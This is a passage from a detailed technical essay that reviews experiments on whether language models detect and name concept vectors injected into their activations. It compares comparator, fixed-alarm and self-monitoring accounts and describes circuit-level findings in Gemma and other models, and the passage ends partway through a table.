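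Lindsey did not test whether these heads produce the prefill answers. If they do, a check that also works for bananas and sums would explain the answers without any representation of a self.

### When a thought comes before the act

People can also say they intended an act they did not choose if a matching thought comes shortly before it. In 1999, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley had two people move a cursor together over a screen of small objects, stopping every so often. One was an accomplice, who on some trials made the cursor stop at a particular object. The other heard the object's name through headphones 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. People rated the stop as more intentional when they heard the name 1 or 5 seconds before it than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

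In 2004, Wegner, Betsy Sparrow and Lea Winerman found a similar effect with other people's hands. Participants watched themselves in a mirror while someone hidden behind them reached forward and made gestures, with their hands appearing where the participant's own would normally be. Participants felt more control over the hands if they heard an instruction for each gesture beforehand.

In Wegner and Wheatley's theory of apparent mental causation, people feel they caused an act when a thought comes shortly before it, fits it, and has no obvious competitor as the cause. Lindsey's controls remove the first two conditions in turn, by injecting the concept after the prefill or by injecting a concept that doesn't match it. One could test the third by telling the model that someone else sometimes writes its replies and seeing whether it still claims "bread" as its own after the injection. Wang and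 colleagues found that warning models about prefills increased detection but also made them disown more text that hadn't been tampered with. The possibility of another author seems to affect their judgement, as the third condition would suggest.

The mirror experiment is in some ways a closer parallel than the motor comparator. Participants sent no command to the other person's hands, so they had no efference copy for those movements, but hearing about the gesture in advance gave them some sense of control. Injecting the vector for "bread" likewise supplies an earlier thought without a command. The model could correctly detect that the thought and the word match and still be wrong about where the thought came from. Its answer could result from the absence of an error signal, as the comparator account holds, or from a representation of "bread" as something it had been thinking about, as the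 self-monitoring account holds.

### Crossing expectation with injection

For injected thoughts, the equivalent experiment would independently vary whether a concept is predictable from the context and whether the experimenter injects it. Published studies cover parts of this design.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald prefilled the model's earlier turn with a concept word and then injected the same concept. If the word had made the concept expected, a model relying on a comparator should have reported fewer injections. Instead, detection mostly rose, by up to 11.4 percentage points in Qwen and 7.8 in Llama, and correct identification rose by up to 17.7 and 9.3 points. But a lone "Bread." is a strange reply to an explanation of the experiment, so it may not have made bread any more expected. The study compared the matching word with "Ok.", so it is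 also unclear whether a different odd word would have raised detection and identification as much.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected the same concepts into Gemma-3-27B while showing it different pictures. The model reported 44.7% of injections with a grey picture and 15.3% with a picture of an unrelated object. An unrelated object should not make the injected concept less surprising, so a simple comparator would not explain the drop. A precision-weighted comparator could, if activity varies more when there is an object to describe. Pictures of the injected concept itself would help test whether a comparator produces the reports, because they would change what is expected while still showing an object.

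Text can also activate a concept without an injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* put concept words in the positions where it usually injected vectors, and found that models rarely identified those positions as altered. Singh and colleagues tested the same condition with prompts that described the model as obsessed with a concept.

A full version of the experiment has to make the injected *activity* expected, and mentioning the concept isn't enough to do that. Suppose activity for "bread" averages 0 in a text about tax law and 2 in a text about baking, and an injection adds 2. If the comparator predicts the average, its error is 2 in both texts. The injection is less surprising in the baking text only if activity for "bread" also varies more there. With a standard deviation of 0.5 for tax law and 1.5 for baking, the squared error divided by the variance is 2²/0.5²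 = 16 for tax law and 2²/1.5² = 1.8 for baking. A comparator with a threshold of 6 would report the injection only in the tax law text.

Repeating the injection, as the tapping experiment repeated the delay, would change the prediction more directly:

1. Have the model copy out 20 neutral sentences with "bread" injected into each, at a strength that still allows accurate copying. Leave the altered activations in the context.
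2. Give it one more sentence of the same kind, with "bread", "silver" or nothing injected.
3. Remove the vector, explain what an injection is, and ask whether there was one during the last sentence and which concept was active.
4. Repeat the procedure with 20 sentences that contain no injection.

The three accounts predict different results for the two versions of the design:

| Trial | Fixed alarm | Comparator | Self-monitoring |
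|---|---|---|---|
| Tax text, nothing injected | Silent | Silent | Reports nothing unusual |
| Tax text, "bread" injected | Reports it | Reports it | Says that bread is active without a reason |
| Baking text, nothing injected | May report bread | Silent | Says that bread is active because of the text |
| Baking text, "bread" injected | Reports it at least as often as in the tax text | Reports it less often if bread activity normally varies more there | Says that bread is active, but may miss the injection |
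| 20 injections of "bread", then "bread" | Reports it as before | Falls silent | Can still say that bread is active |
| 20 injections of "bread", then nothing | Silent | Reports that something is off | Can say that bread is no longer active |
| 20 injections of "bread", then "silver" | Reports it as before | Reports it | Says that silver is active and new |

The last two rows test whether a model that stopped reporting "bread" after 20 injections had simply become less responsive to all injections. If it had, it would also miss "silver" and would not react when "bread" was absent. A comparator should react to both changes. If the model kept reporting "bread", the result would be harder to interpret, because a comparator might be unable to learn a new expectation from 20 sentences.

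Each concept should be expected in some trials and unexpected in others, since models detect some concepts much more readily than others. Concepts with middling detection rates are best because they leave room for a change in either direction. The contexts should also be alike in what they suggest about AI. In the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a poetic document raised the rate of yes answers to 47% without any injection, and injecting a concept then lowered it. A comparison of log-odds can allow for such differences in the starting level:

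I = [L(unexpected, injected) − L(unexpected, none)] − [L(expected, injected) − L(expected, none)]

L is the log-odds of reporting an injection. If L rises from −5 to +1 for an unexpected concept and from −4 to −3 for an expected one, then I, the difference between the two rises, is 6 − 1 = 5. A positive I means that expectation weakens the effect of the injection, as the comparator hypothesis predicts. With only yes-or-no reports, an experimenter needs about 80 independent trials in each injected condition for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the reporting rate from 40% to 20% at the 5% significance level. Trials that reuse a concept are not fully independent, so the experiment needs many concepts as well as many trials.

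## Check what the model knows about the injection

When a model reports an injected thought, an experimenter can also ask what the thought is about and whose activity it is in. A comparator that passes on only the sum of its squared errors, d², could not help the model answer either question, because many different vectors give the same total and nothing in the total shows which system it came from. A comparator that passes on the whole error could help more with what the thought is about, but the error would still have no label showing whose activity it came from.

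### Why the wrong guess is usually "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald put both questions to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 821 concepts, Lindsey's 50 words and 771 other common nouns, and told the models in the prompt that half of the trials would contain an injection. Qwen reported up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama up to 31.7%, but Llama needed stronger injections. At strengths from 3 to 6, Llama reported fewer than a quarter of them even at its best layer. At strengths from 7 to 10, many of its replies stopped making sense when the injection came late in the network.

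Both models were much worse at naming the concept, even though the grader accepted loose matches such as "weather" for "lightning" and "hamburger" for "food". "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses.

When a prompt tells Qwen to name a word and nothing has been injected, it gives "apple" a probability of 96.9%. A model that had detected something odd and then had to supply a word might well fall back on this default. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama gives "apple" a probability of about 0.01% on the same request, and "apple" was still its most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. In Lindsey's control trials, where nothing was injected, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 most often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant". Models from three companies therefore often produce "apple", which may be a typical example of a thing to think about in their training text.

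The injections may also bias Qwen towards fruit. It denied having a special interest in fruits when nothing was injected, but claimed one on 22.7% of trials with an injection. None of the ten concepts used in that check was a fruit.

### The right word comes late

Lederman and Mahowald also counted how many words Qwen wrote before it named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 words when it was at layer 35. They ran every combination of concept, layer and strength four times in this experiment, and Qwen named the concept correctly all four times for only 9 of the 6,568 combinations.

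If the model could read the concept off its own state, one would expect the right word to appear as quickly as "apple". But the vector stayed active while the model wrote, so the concept became more likely to appear as the text grew longer. Lederman and Mahowald tested this effect by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen then reported about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the right concept far less often, especially after injections in the middle and later layers. Much of its apparent knowledge of the concept must therefore have come from the vector's effect on its writing, though detection did not depend on that effect.

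The results for the out-of-place word in the model's own turn are consistent with this. A word that matched the injected concept, such as "Blood." for "blood", raised identification more than detection. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects by some internal means that something is unusual, then works out what it was from other evidence. The matching word is probably part of that evidence.

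The effects of the visible word and the vector might also add together, since each makes the model more likely to write "blood". An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by writing "Blood." in the model's turn and injecting the vector for "silver". If the model searches the conversation for a likely injected word, it should answer "blood".

### Evidence that some content gets through

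Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before questioning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Giving the model a document on AI introspection raised its rate of reports from 0.3% to 39.9%, and they wanted to know whether the document also made the concept easier to recover. They found more information about it in the model.

To find out, they injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to pick it from a numbered list, which they shuffled between trials. They did not use the number the model finally wrote. Instead they used the logit lens, a technique that converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. They read off the probability of each number at layer 62 of 64 and left out the option "no injection". They then calculated the mutual information between the injected concept and the choice:

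I = H(choice) − H(choice | injected concept)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. I is zero if the model's choice is unrelated to the injection, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if the choice is always right. The document raised I from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. With the document, the model's choices had an entropy of about 2.06 bits, which fell to about 1.01 bits once the injected concept was known. One bit is enough to sort concepts into two equal groups without error, but not to identify which of the nine was injected.

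The gain is very uneven. The table shows the probability layer 62 gave each concept when the document was in the prompt. The right-hand column follows from the overall averages that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues publish.

| Concept | Probability when injected | Average when another concept was injected |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 35.9% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 24.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 0.6% |
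| Music | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Death | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Creativity | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The correct concept received 29.7% of the probability on average, against 11.1% by chance. But "programming" and "truth" together received three quarters of the probability whichever concept the researchers injected, so their high scores partly reflect a preference like the one for "apple". A model trained to write code may well have "programming" as its default. "Love" is better evidence, because layer 62 rarely gave it a high probability unless it was the injected concept.

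These results conflict less with Lederman and Mahowald's than they seem to. Choosing a concept from nine options is easier than naming it unaided, just as people can recognise a name they couldn't recall. Identifying one of 821 equally likely concepts takes 9.7 bits, so a faint trace of the injected concept could be enough for the model to choose it from a short list but too weak to stop it answering "apple" to an open question.

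### Persisting is not the same as being recognised

Lederman and Mahowald object that such a readout shows only that the effects of steering persist. Injecting "love" shifts the stored activations for the earlier text towards that concept. When the list appears, "love" fits those activations best, as it would if the text had been about love. The model could therefore choose correctly without detecting the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and claim only that the model's responses carry information about which concept they injected.

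Such a trace can persist even in an untrained network. Rubin and colleagues injected random vectors into one of nine sentences, without instructions or a question. A probe that read the activations just after the list identified the right sentence 31.5% of the time. After another 256 tokens of text, it still did so 21.5% of the time, compared with about 11% when nothing had been injected. The probe identified where the injection was rather than what it contained, but no one would say that an untrained network had recognised these traces.

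In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' own data, too, detecting an injection and having information about its content don't always go together. The highest mutual information, 1.66 bits, came from a poetically worded question under which the model detected injections no better than chance. Across all 24 prompts, sensitivity to injections correlated with information about the concept (r = 0.68), but two larger models showed no significant correlation.

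The model also seems not to know what kind of change the researchers made. Using the same document, it distinguished changed from unchanged trials with 84% accuracy when the prompt falsely said that they had fine-tuned the weights towards a concept, and with 70% accuracy when the prompt correctly described the injection. It did about equally well when asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", which concerns the concept's prominence rather than its origin.

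One could test for recognition by asking the model a second question about the same list, such as which of the nine would make a good topic for the next message. The injected concept should stand out more in the answer about injections if the model recognizes the injection, and about equally in both answers if the trace merely persists.

### Vectors that don't stand for a concept

Random and reversed vectors disturb the model's activations without carrying a concept. Reversing a concept vector turns "more dust than average" into "less dust than average", which has no name. In Lindsey's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 reported reversed vectors about as readily as ordinary ones. The thoughts it claimed to detect under reversed and random vectors followed no pattern and included "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness". Lindsey suspects the model made these up, although it may really have detected the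 disturbance.

A comparator's summed error predicts the result for reversed vectors, because squaring removes the sign:

d²(−αv) = Σ (−αvᵢ)²/σᵢ² = Σ (αvᵢ)²/σᵢ² = d²(αv)

A bank of fixed alarms that covers both directions would produce the same result, so the result does not distinguish a comparator from such alarms. It does show that a model can report an injection that has no obvious content.

The summed error explains the results for random vectors much less well. Opus 4.1 noticed them only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then on 9 of 100 trials. A comparator that weights its errors by their precision and covers every axis should detect random vectors more easily than concept vectors of the same length. A concept vector probably lies mostly along axes on which ordinary texts differ, because it is made by subtracting recordings of ordinary texts. In the earlier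 example with variances of 4 and 0.25, a vector of length 2 along the first axis gave a d² of 1. A random vector of the same length might have its squared length split equally between the two axes, which would give a d² of 2/4 + 2/0.25 = 8.5.

The models do the opposite. Either the detector covers only some directions, as Lindsey suggested, or the later layers dampen meaningless noise before it reaches the detector. So a detector can respond to some injections and not others without giving the model any information about which concept is active. Lederman and Mahowald list the ten concepts that each model detected best, and the lists have no word in common, which suggests that the selection depends more on the network than on the meaning.

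### Whose thought is it?

To test whether the model knows which model received the injection, Lederman and Mahowald showed it a transcript of the injection conversation and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into the *other* model, the one in the transcript. They injected the vector into the model reading the transcript. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that this reader is the same steered model, so it is not an independent observer. Even an independent observer could learn nothing about the injection from the transcript, because the words are the same with or without one. The comparison instead tests whether the model assigns the disturbance to itself or to whichever model the question mentions.

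With injections at layers 25 to 35 of Qwen and 40 to 50 of Llama, the models reported far more injections in themselves than in the other model. With injections at later layers, they increasingly reported injections in the other model too. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald inferred two mechanisms. One was probability matching, in which the model assigns the text a low probability and concludes that something has happened. An injected model should assign a low probability to an ordinary transcript whichever model the transcript is about, so probability matching cannot explain why injections at the earlier layers led models to report injections mainly in themselves. To explain those reports, Lederman and Mahowald proposed a second mechanism, in which the model has direct access to its own state.

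The models seemed to judge another model by how odd its text was, but not themselves. When the model in the transcript said "Blood." instead of "Ok.", Qwen judged that model to have an injected thought on 58% of trials without any injection, and Llama did so on 29%, which is a sensible inference from strange text. Injecting "blood" into Qwen lowered its figure to as little as 34%, as probability matching predicts, presumably because the word no longer looked strange. But when the same word was in the model's own turn, neither model reported an injection on control trials, and when the concept was injected, they reported an injection more often than they did with "Ok."

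The questions about the other model also followed a long transcript, while those about the model itself came in a short live conversation. So Lederman and Mahowald wrote long prompts in which the transcript showed a conversation between the researcher and "yourself". With early injections, the model now reported about as few injections in itself as it had in the other model, even when it was told to answer from its current internals. They concluded that prompt length had produced the gap, and were no longer confident in direct access.

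Length may not be the cause either, because the longer prompts also turned a live conversation into a quoted one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added several paragraphs of meaningless Latin to their prompts, which raised accuracy on the question about a salient concept from 68% to 84%. They used a different model and method, but their result shows that extra text doesn't always suppress reports. Adding filler to the live conversation to match the length of the longer prompts would separate the two explanations.

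Lederman and Mahowald then shortened the other prompt instead. They addressed the model as "you, Qwen" and asked about injections into a second participant called "Chat". Qwen reported injections in Chat much more often than it had after the long transcript, though often still less than in itself. The remaining difference is some evidence for direct access, but Lederman and Mahowald give it little weight because the results change so much with the prompt and because conversations with a role for Chat were new to Qwen.

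### Hands and a cow

Other controls kept the wording of the experiment but changed the claim the model had to judge. Besides the question about another model, Lederman and Mahowald asked about the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Injections could raise the rate of yes answers to such questions. For example, Qwen always answered no to the cow question without an injection, but answered yes on 12–16% of trials with an injection at layer 30.

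Lederman and Mahowald consider this 14% rate far enough below the 30–60% for injected thoughts to support genuine detection. In log-odds, however, 14% is −1.8 and 45%, a rate within that range, is −0.2. The same increase in log-odds could therefore have produced both rates if the question about the cow started 1.6 lower, as a question about an absurd claim easily could. The result is compatible with real detection, but some of the reports may come from a general tendency to say yes once a conversation is about injected thoughts.

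### Inventing reasons, as people do

Lederman and Mahowald think the models' mixture of detection and guesswork resembles human introspection as Nisbett and Wilson described it in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Nisbett and Wilson argued that people usually explain why they did something by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by looking inward, so they are right only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

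In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Such pairs doubled the share of target words from 10% to 20% on average. Almost all the students remembered the pairs, but hardly any mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. In another experiment, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered.

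Nisbett and Wilson showed that such explanations come from general knowledge. Of the students who read a story that included a description of a baby's messy crib, 86% said the passage had increased the story's emotional impact, but it had made no measurable difference. Students who read the story without the passage predicted almost the same effect that the others had reported, so those who had read the passage knew no more about its influence than those who had not.

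"Apple" resembles the remark about the best-known brand, and an experimenter could test the resemblance in the same way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* prefills a yes for forced identification. The experimenter could prefill the same yes on trials without an injection and record the guesses. If the wrong guesses of injected models have the same distribution, they contain no more information about the model's state than an outsider's guess would.

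The other half of the comparison is weaker. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's participants noticed nothing, rather than noticing something unusual and misnaming it. Nisbett and Wilson stress that people sometimes cannot report that any process took place at all. A model that reliably detects an injection has done something these participants did not.

The participants also explained themselves seconds or minutes afterwards, and Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people might do better if they were interrupted during the process and told to attend to it. Concept injection comes close to those conditions, so a model's failure to name the concept is better evidence about its access than the shoppers' failure to mention the position of the stockings. The human evidence is also less one-sided than its reputation suggests, since critics who reanalysed data from a related study by Nisbett and Bellows concluded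 that participants did have some access to their mental processes.

### What a blind detector leaves open

A summed error easily explains why a model could detect an injection and then say "apple". But the same answers would come from a simple kind of self-monitoring, in which the model represents only that something unusual is happening in its own processing. Lindsey's criteria allow for this, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* treats anomaly detection as a possible first stage of introspection. Naming the concept correctly would not settle which explanation is right either, since an error vector or a persisting trace could supply the name.

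The question about the owner separates the accounts better. If the model has only an unlabelled error signal, it should report an injection in whichever model the question mentions, as long as the prompts are otherwise alike. Qwen's answers about Chat tend to fit this prediction. A defender of self-monitoring could explain them by saying that a model has little practice keeping two speakers' states apart when it processes both speakers' turns itself.

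A fairer test would use two short prompts with ordinary roles and equal length that differ only in a name. It would stop the injection before the question. The experimenter would compare how much the injection raises the log-odds of "yes" for each owner, which corrects for any difference in the starting log-odds. A larger rise for the model itself would be evidence of an ownership label, even if its output still described the thought as being about an apple.

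## Look for the mechanism inside the network

A fixed alarm, a comparator and a self-monitor can often give the same answers, so researchers may not be able to tell them apart from behaviour alone. With an open-weight model, they can also change internal parts one at a time and see how each change affects the answer. In the most detailed study of this kind, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues traced how an injected vector leads Gemma-3-27B to answer yes or no.

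The experiment covered 500 concepts, including Lindsey's 50. Each concept's vector was injected 100 times at layer 37 of 62. The model reported 38.2% of the injections on average, but the rates for individual concepts ranged from 0% to 100%. It missed 63 concepts every time, among them "silk", "mirrors" and "irony". It reported another 55 at least 90% of the time, including "garlic" and "chocolate". An account of the mechanism has to explain this spread as well as the average.

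### Which layers matter

Macar and colleagues used two kinds of intervention, ablation and patching. For ablation, they injected a concept and, in one layer at a time, replaced the output of the MLP or the attention heads with its average from trials without an injection. If detection fell, then detection had depended on how that component responded to the injection. For patching, they copied a component's output from a run with an injection into a run without one and checked whether the model reported an injection.

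Ablating the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only part that significantly raised detection when patched into a normal run. Layer 45 mattered most whether the injection was at layer 37 or layer 29, so its importance does not come from being a fixed distance above the injection. More than 60% of the detections remained without it, so other layers must also contribute. Ablating a whole layer of attention heads made little difference.

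### Features that hold the answer at "no"

An MLP's neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one by one. Macar and colleagues therefore used transcoders, which are separate networks that imitate an MLP layer. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it imitates, and only a few of these units, called features, are active at once. Theirs had about 262,000 features per layer. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable in text and pushes the residual stream in its own direction.

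To find features that affect the choice between "yes" and "no", the researchers multiplied each feature's activity by how far its direction favours one answer over the other. They took the 200 features that most strongly favoured "no" as candidate "gates". In ordinary text, the top-ranked gate, in layer 45, activates just before emphatic refusals and negative answers, such as "a strict no-no".

This gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the vector is injected more strongly in either direction, so a graph of activity against strength looks like an upside-down V. Macar and colleagues picked the gates because they push towards "no", not because of how they respond to injections, so this shape is not an artifact of the selection.

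Injections turn the gates down, so "ablating" a gate here means turning it back up to its level without an injection. When the researchers did this during injections, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they instead copied the lowered gate levels into runs without an injection, the model still reported one on up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that most strongly favoured "yes" had no comparable effect in either test. An injection therefore seems to produce a "yes" mainly by removing support for "no".

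That raises the problem of response bias again, inside the network. If the top gate supports "no" in many kinds of text, turning it down might also change the answers to unrelated questions. To test this, an experimenter could copy the lowered gate levels into runs that ask whether the Earth is flat, or that ask questions with no clear answer. The gates would be specific to reports of injections only if the log-odds of those answers hardly changed.

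### Many weak detectors below the gates

The features that likely turn the gates down when a vector is injected are those that become steadily more active as the injection grows. Macar and colleagues kept the ones whose activity correlates with detection and naming and whose output lowers the top gates, and call them "evidence carriers". There are hundreds of thousands of them, most densely in layer 38. Some respond to topics such as geology, and others to interjections or informal changes of subject.

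No small group of carriers is essential. Resetting 441,000 of them, about 7% of all the features in layers 38 to 61, cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Copying all of them into normal runs produced reports on only about 10.5% of trials. Resetting the carriers also roughly doubled the activity of the top gate for six example concepts, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. That increase is partly a result of how the researchers selected the carriers, because they chose features whose output opposes the gates. The fall in detection is better evidence that the carriers matter.

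A simplified version of the circuit has two steps:

cᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h' − bᵢ)

g = max(0, g₀ − k₁c₁ − k₂c₂ − …)

Each carrier, cᵢ, stays inactive until activity along its direction, wᵢ, passes a limit, bᵢ. The gate, g, starts at g₀, and each carrier lowers it by the carrier's activity times a weight, kᵢ. Suppose g₀ is 4,000, one carrier responds to "dust" and another to the reverse of "dust", and both have a limit of 0 and a weight of 500. An injection of +4 activates the first carrier and lowers the gate to 4,000 − 500 × 4 = 2,000. An injection of −4 activates the second carrier and has the same effect. With no injection, the gate stays at 4,000.

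These equations produce an upside-down V without making any prediction. The circuit also explains missed concepts. The top gate falls less for concepts with low detection rates, such as "monuments", perhaps because they activate fewer or weaker carriers.

As a check, the researchers also calculated how much of the injection's effect on the answer passes through each feature:

contribution = (∂A/∂s) × (∂L/∂A)

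Here s is the injection's strength, A is the feature's activity, and L is a score for the model's answer. A feature contributes only if it both responds to the injection and influences the answer. The calculation again identified layer 45 and the same top gate. But it uses the same kind of feature dictionaries as the ablations, so it does not test whether those dictionaries describe the network correctly.

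### Why one "yes" direction is not enough

A simpler explanation would be that detectable concepts happen to have vectors that point partly towards "yes". Macar and colleagues tested a broader version of this idea, in which any single direction decides whether the model detects a concept. They took the difference between the average vector of the often-detected concepts and that of the others, using their split at 32%, and called its direction d. They then split each vector, v, into two parts, with d scaled to length 1:

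v = (v · d)d + rest

Exchanging the first part between the groups did not exchange their detection rates, and exchanging the rest had an effect, so d alone does not determine detection.

| Vectors | Unchanged | Part along d exchanged | Rest exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Seldom detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts clearly carry information. The direction d seems to reflect the style of content. It favours words such as "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous", and it is nearly at right angles to the direction for refusing requests. Some concepts may be easy to detect partly because their vectors resemble confident factual text. Vector length does not explain the difference, since longer vectors were slightly less likely to trigger a report (correlation of −0.15).

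The tests with opposite vectors are also evidence against a single detection direction. Both directions triggered reports in 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts, but in only 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones. The circuit evidently covers some axes much better than others, as a bank of alarms or a comparator with uneven precision might.

### Naming the concept uses other layers

The model detects injected concepts most often when the researchers inject them in the middle layers. But when they prefill its answer with "yes", it names the concept more often the later the layer they inject into, presumably because a vector near the output raises the probability of the concept word more directly.

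The interventions also separate detecting an injection from naming the concept. Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of the detections but reduced correct naming after a prefilled yes only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the carriers reduced it further, to 38.3%. The carriers evidently hold some information about the concept, and most of it is lost when their effects add up in a gate. This gives a mechanism for the behaviour Lederman and Mahowald described, in which a model correctly reports an injection and then guesses "apple". The gate's activation is low for both "bread" and "garlic", so other paths have to supply the word.

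### What training adds

Macar and colleagues also asked when the ability appears. The base version of Gemma answered yes on 42.3% of trials without an injection and on about 40% of trials with one, so its answers did not indicate whether there was an injection. The upside-down V was much weaker in this model, and no single layer stood out. The comparison of features is slightly unfair to the base model because the transcoders were made for the post-trained one, but the tests on whole layers did not use transcoders.

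OLMo-3.1-32B allows a finer comparison because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Discrimination appeared only after DPO. To find out why, the researchers trained the supervised model further on 5,000 pairs in several ways.

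| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Published supervised model | −11.5 points |
| Imitate the better replies | −13.5 points |
| DPO on the pairs | +14.4 points |
| DPO with better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| DPO with better and worse reversed | −21.8 points |

The gain seems to come from the contrast between better and worse replies, since imitating the better replies alone did not help. The topic of the pairs hardly matters. Training only on maths pairs gave +7.8 points and only on multilingual pairs +14.9, although neither set was chosen to teach a model about its own states. DPO on the Gemma base model gave at most +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's post-trained version, so Google's training must include something else that helps.

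More caution cannot explain this improvement, because a stricter threshold on an uninformative signal would lower detections along with false positives. Preference training must make the answer depend on information about the injection. Some of that information was probably present before preference training, since Rubin and colleagues found that a closely related OLMo base model could often pick the altered sentence. On this reading, pretraining supplies many of the carriers, and preference training connects them to the answer through the gates. It is unknown why a contrast between replies about maths would build that connection.

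Weakening a model's learned habit of refusal also raises detection, which suggests that training to deny having inner states hides some of the ability.

The researchers then used 400 concepts to train a single vector to improve reports, and added it at layer 29 on every trial. On 100 new concepts, it raised the rate of detection by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 54.7 points, without false positives. Much of the information needed for a correct report must therefore reach the later layers even when the model answers no.

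The same vector made the model worse at other self-knowledge tasks. It recognised only 16.1% of prefilled replies as not its own, down from 36.3%. It also acknowledged less often that a hint had changed its answer to an exam question, and its replies were about half as long. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly makes the model's reports more assertive. If the vector had strengthened a general monitor, the model should have improved on at least some of these tasks.

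### Attention heads that control whether and where

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* looked for a circuit without using transcoders, which only approximate an MLP. It used the task in which a model names one of ten positions or answers "none", and searched three smaller models for groups of attention heads that control the answer. In each model, 32 heads in the middle layers had a large effect on whether the model named any position. The paper calls these gate heads, but they are unrelated to the gate features in Gemma's MLPs.

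| Model | "None" with an injection | Same, gate heads reset to normal | Names a position without an injection | Same, gate heads copied from an injected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 81.5% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3% | 60.7% | 37.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 80.7% | 12.2% | 62.6% |

One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position the models name. When the gate heads' output came from an injection at one position and the router heads' output came from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position on 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3–5%.

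The finding that attention heads matter need not conflict with Macar and colleagues' results. In the location task, the vector is at an earlier word, so attention has to carry the information to the position where the model answers. In Lindsey's set-up, the vector is also present at the answer position, so an MLP there can respond to it directly.

The paper interprets its circuit as possible metacognition, because the model can still hold information about the position when the gate heads are off and it answers "none". This finding rules out a direct translation of the disturbance into a position, but little more. A fire-alarm panel may also have separate circuits for sounding the siren and lighting up the zone, yet it does not represent its own state as its own.

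Its results with random vectors are more informative. Although these vectors were as long as the concept vectors, the models named positions about as often as on trials without an injection (3.4% against 3.3% in Qwen, for example). The paper takes this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best but did not select the random vectors. Even so, the result agrees with Claude's weak response to random vectors, and it too counts against a comparator that covers every axis.

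Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that coverage can also depend on position. In Gemma-3-27B, random vectors added to the model's answer never triggered a report of an injection, but strong ones added at the image positions triggered one on up to 46% of trials. Vectors for visual concepts added there led the model to report seeing the object, and hardly ever to report an injection. The random vectors in that comparison were four times as strong as the concept vectors, so strength may explain some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that the detector's baseline for normal activity, if it has one, differs between pictures and text.

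### Is there a prediction in the circuit?

To find a comparator in a circuit, one needs to show three things:

- Some activity represents what the context makes likely, and it does so even when nobody injects anything.
- A later signal rises with the actual activity and falls with the predicted activity.
- Changing the prediction alone, while the actual activity stays the same, changes the report.

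So far the circuit in Gemma looks more like a bank of fixed alarms than a comparator. The researchers labeled each feature by the ordinary text that activates it most, and the carrier for "granite" responds to geological terms in text about geology, where such terms are predictable. A signal that carried only prediction error should be fairly weak there. Subtraction could still happen further up, where the carriers combine.

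The small effect of ablating attention is not evidence against a comparator. The ablations replaced an attention layer's output with its normal average, which removes the layer's response to the injection but keeps whatever it normally contributes from the context. If that contribution includes a prediction, the ablation leaves the prediction in place.

There is some evidence that context reaches the detector. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested where a picture of an unrelated object interferes with Gemma's reports by replacing the picture's activations with those of a plain grey picture from a chosen layer upwards. Starting at layer 15 or below restored correct reports to the grey-picture rate, but starting at layer 25 or above did not. So information from the picture reaches the text positions between those layers, well below the injection layer, and later suppresses the report. But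 this effect may not involve any prediction of the injected concept. The picture might instead raise the gates in general, or lead the model to treat the concept as something it sees.

A more decisive test could use the upside-down V itself. Take again the example in which "dust" activity is 0 in a conversation about tax law and 2 in one about cleaning. If the gate responds to the distance from a fixed normal level of 0, it should peak in the cleaning conversation when an injection of −2 cancels the dust activity. If it responds to the distance from what the context predicts, it should peak when there is no injection. With the numbers from the simplified circuit, the gate's activity would be:

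| Injection | Tax law, either device | Cleaning, fixed alarms | Cleaning, comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
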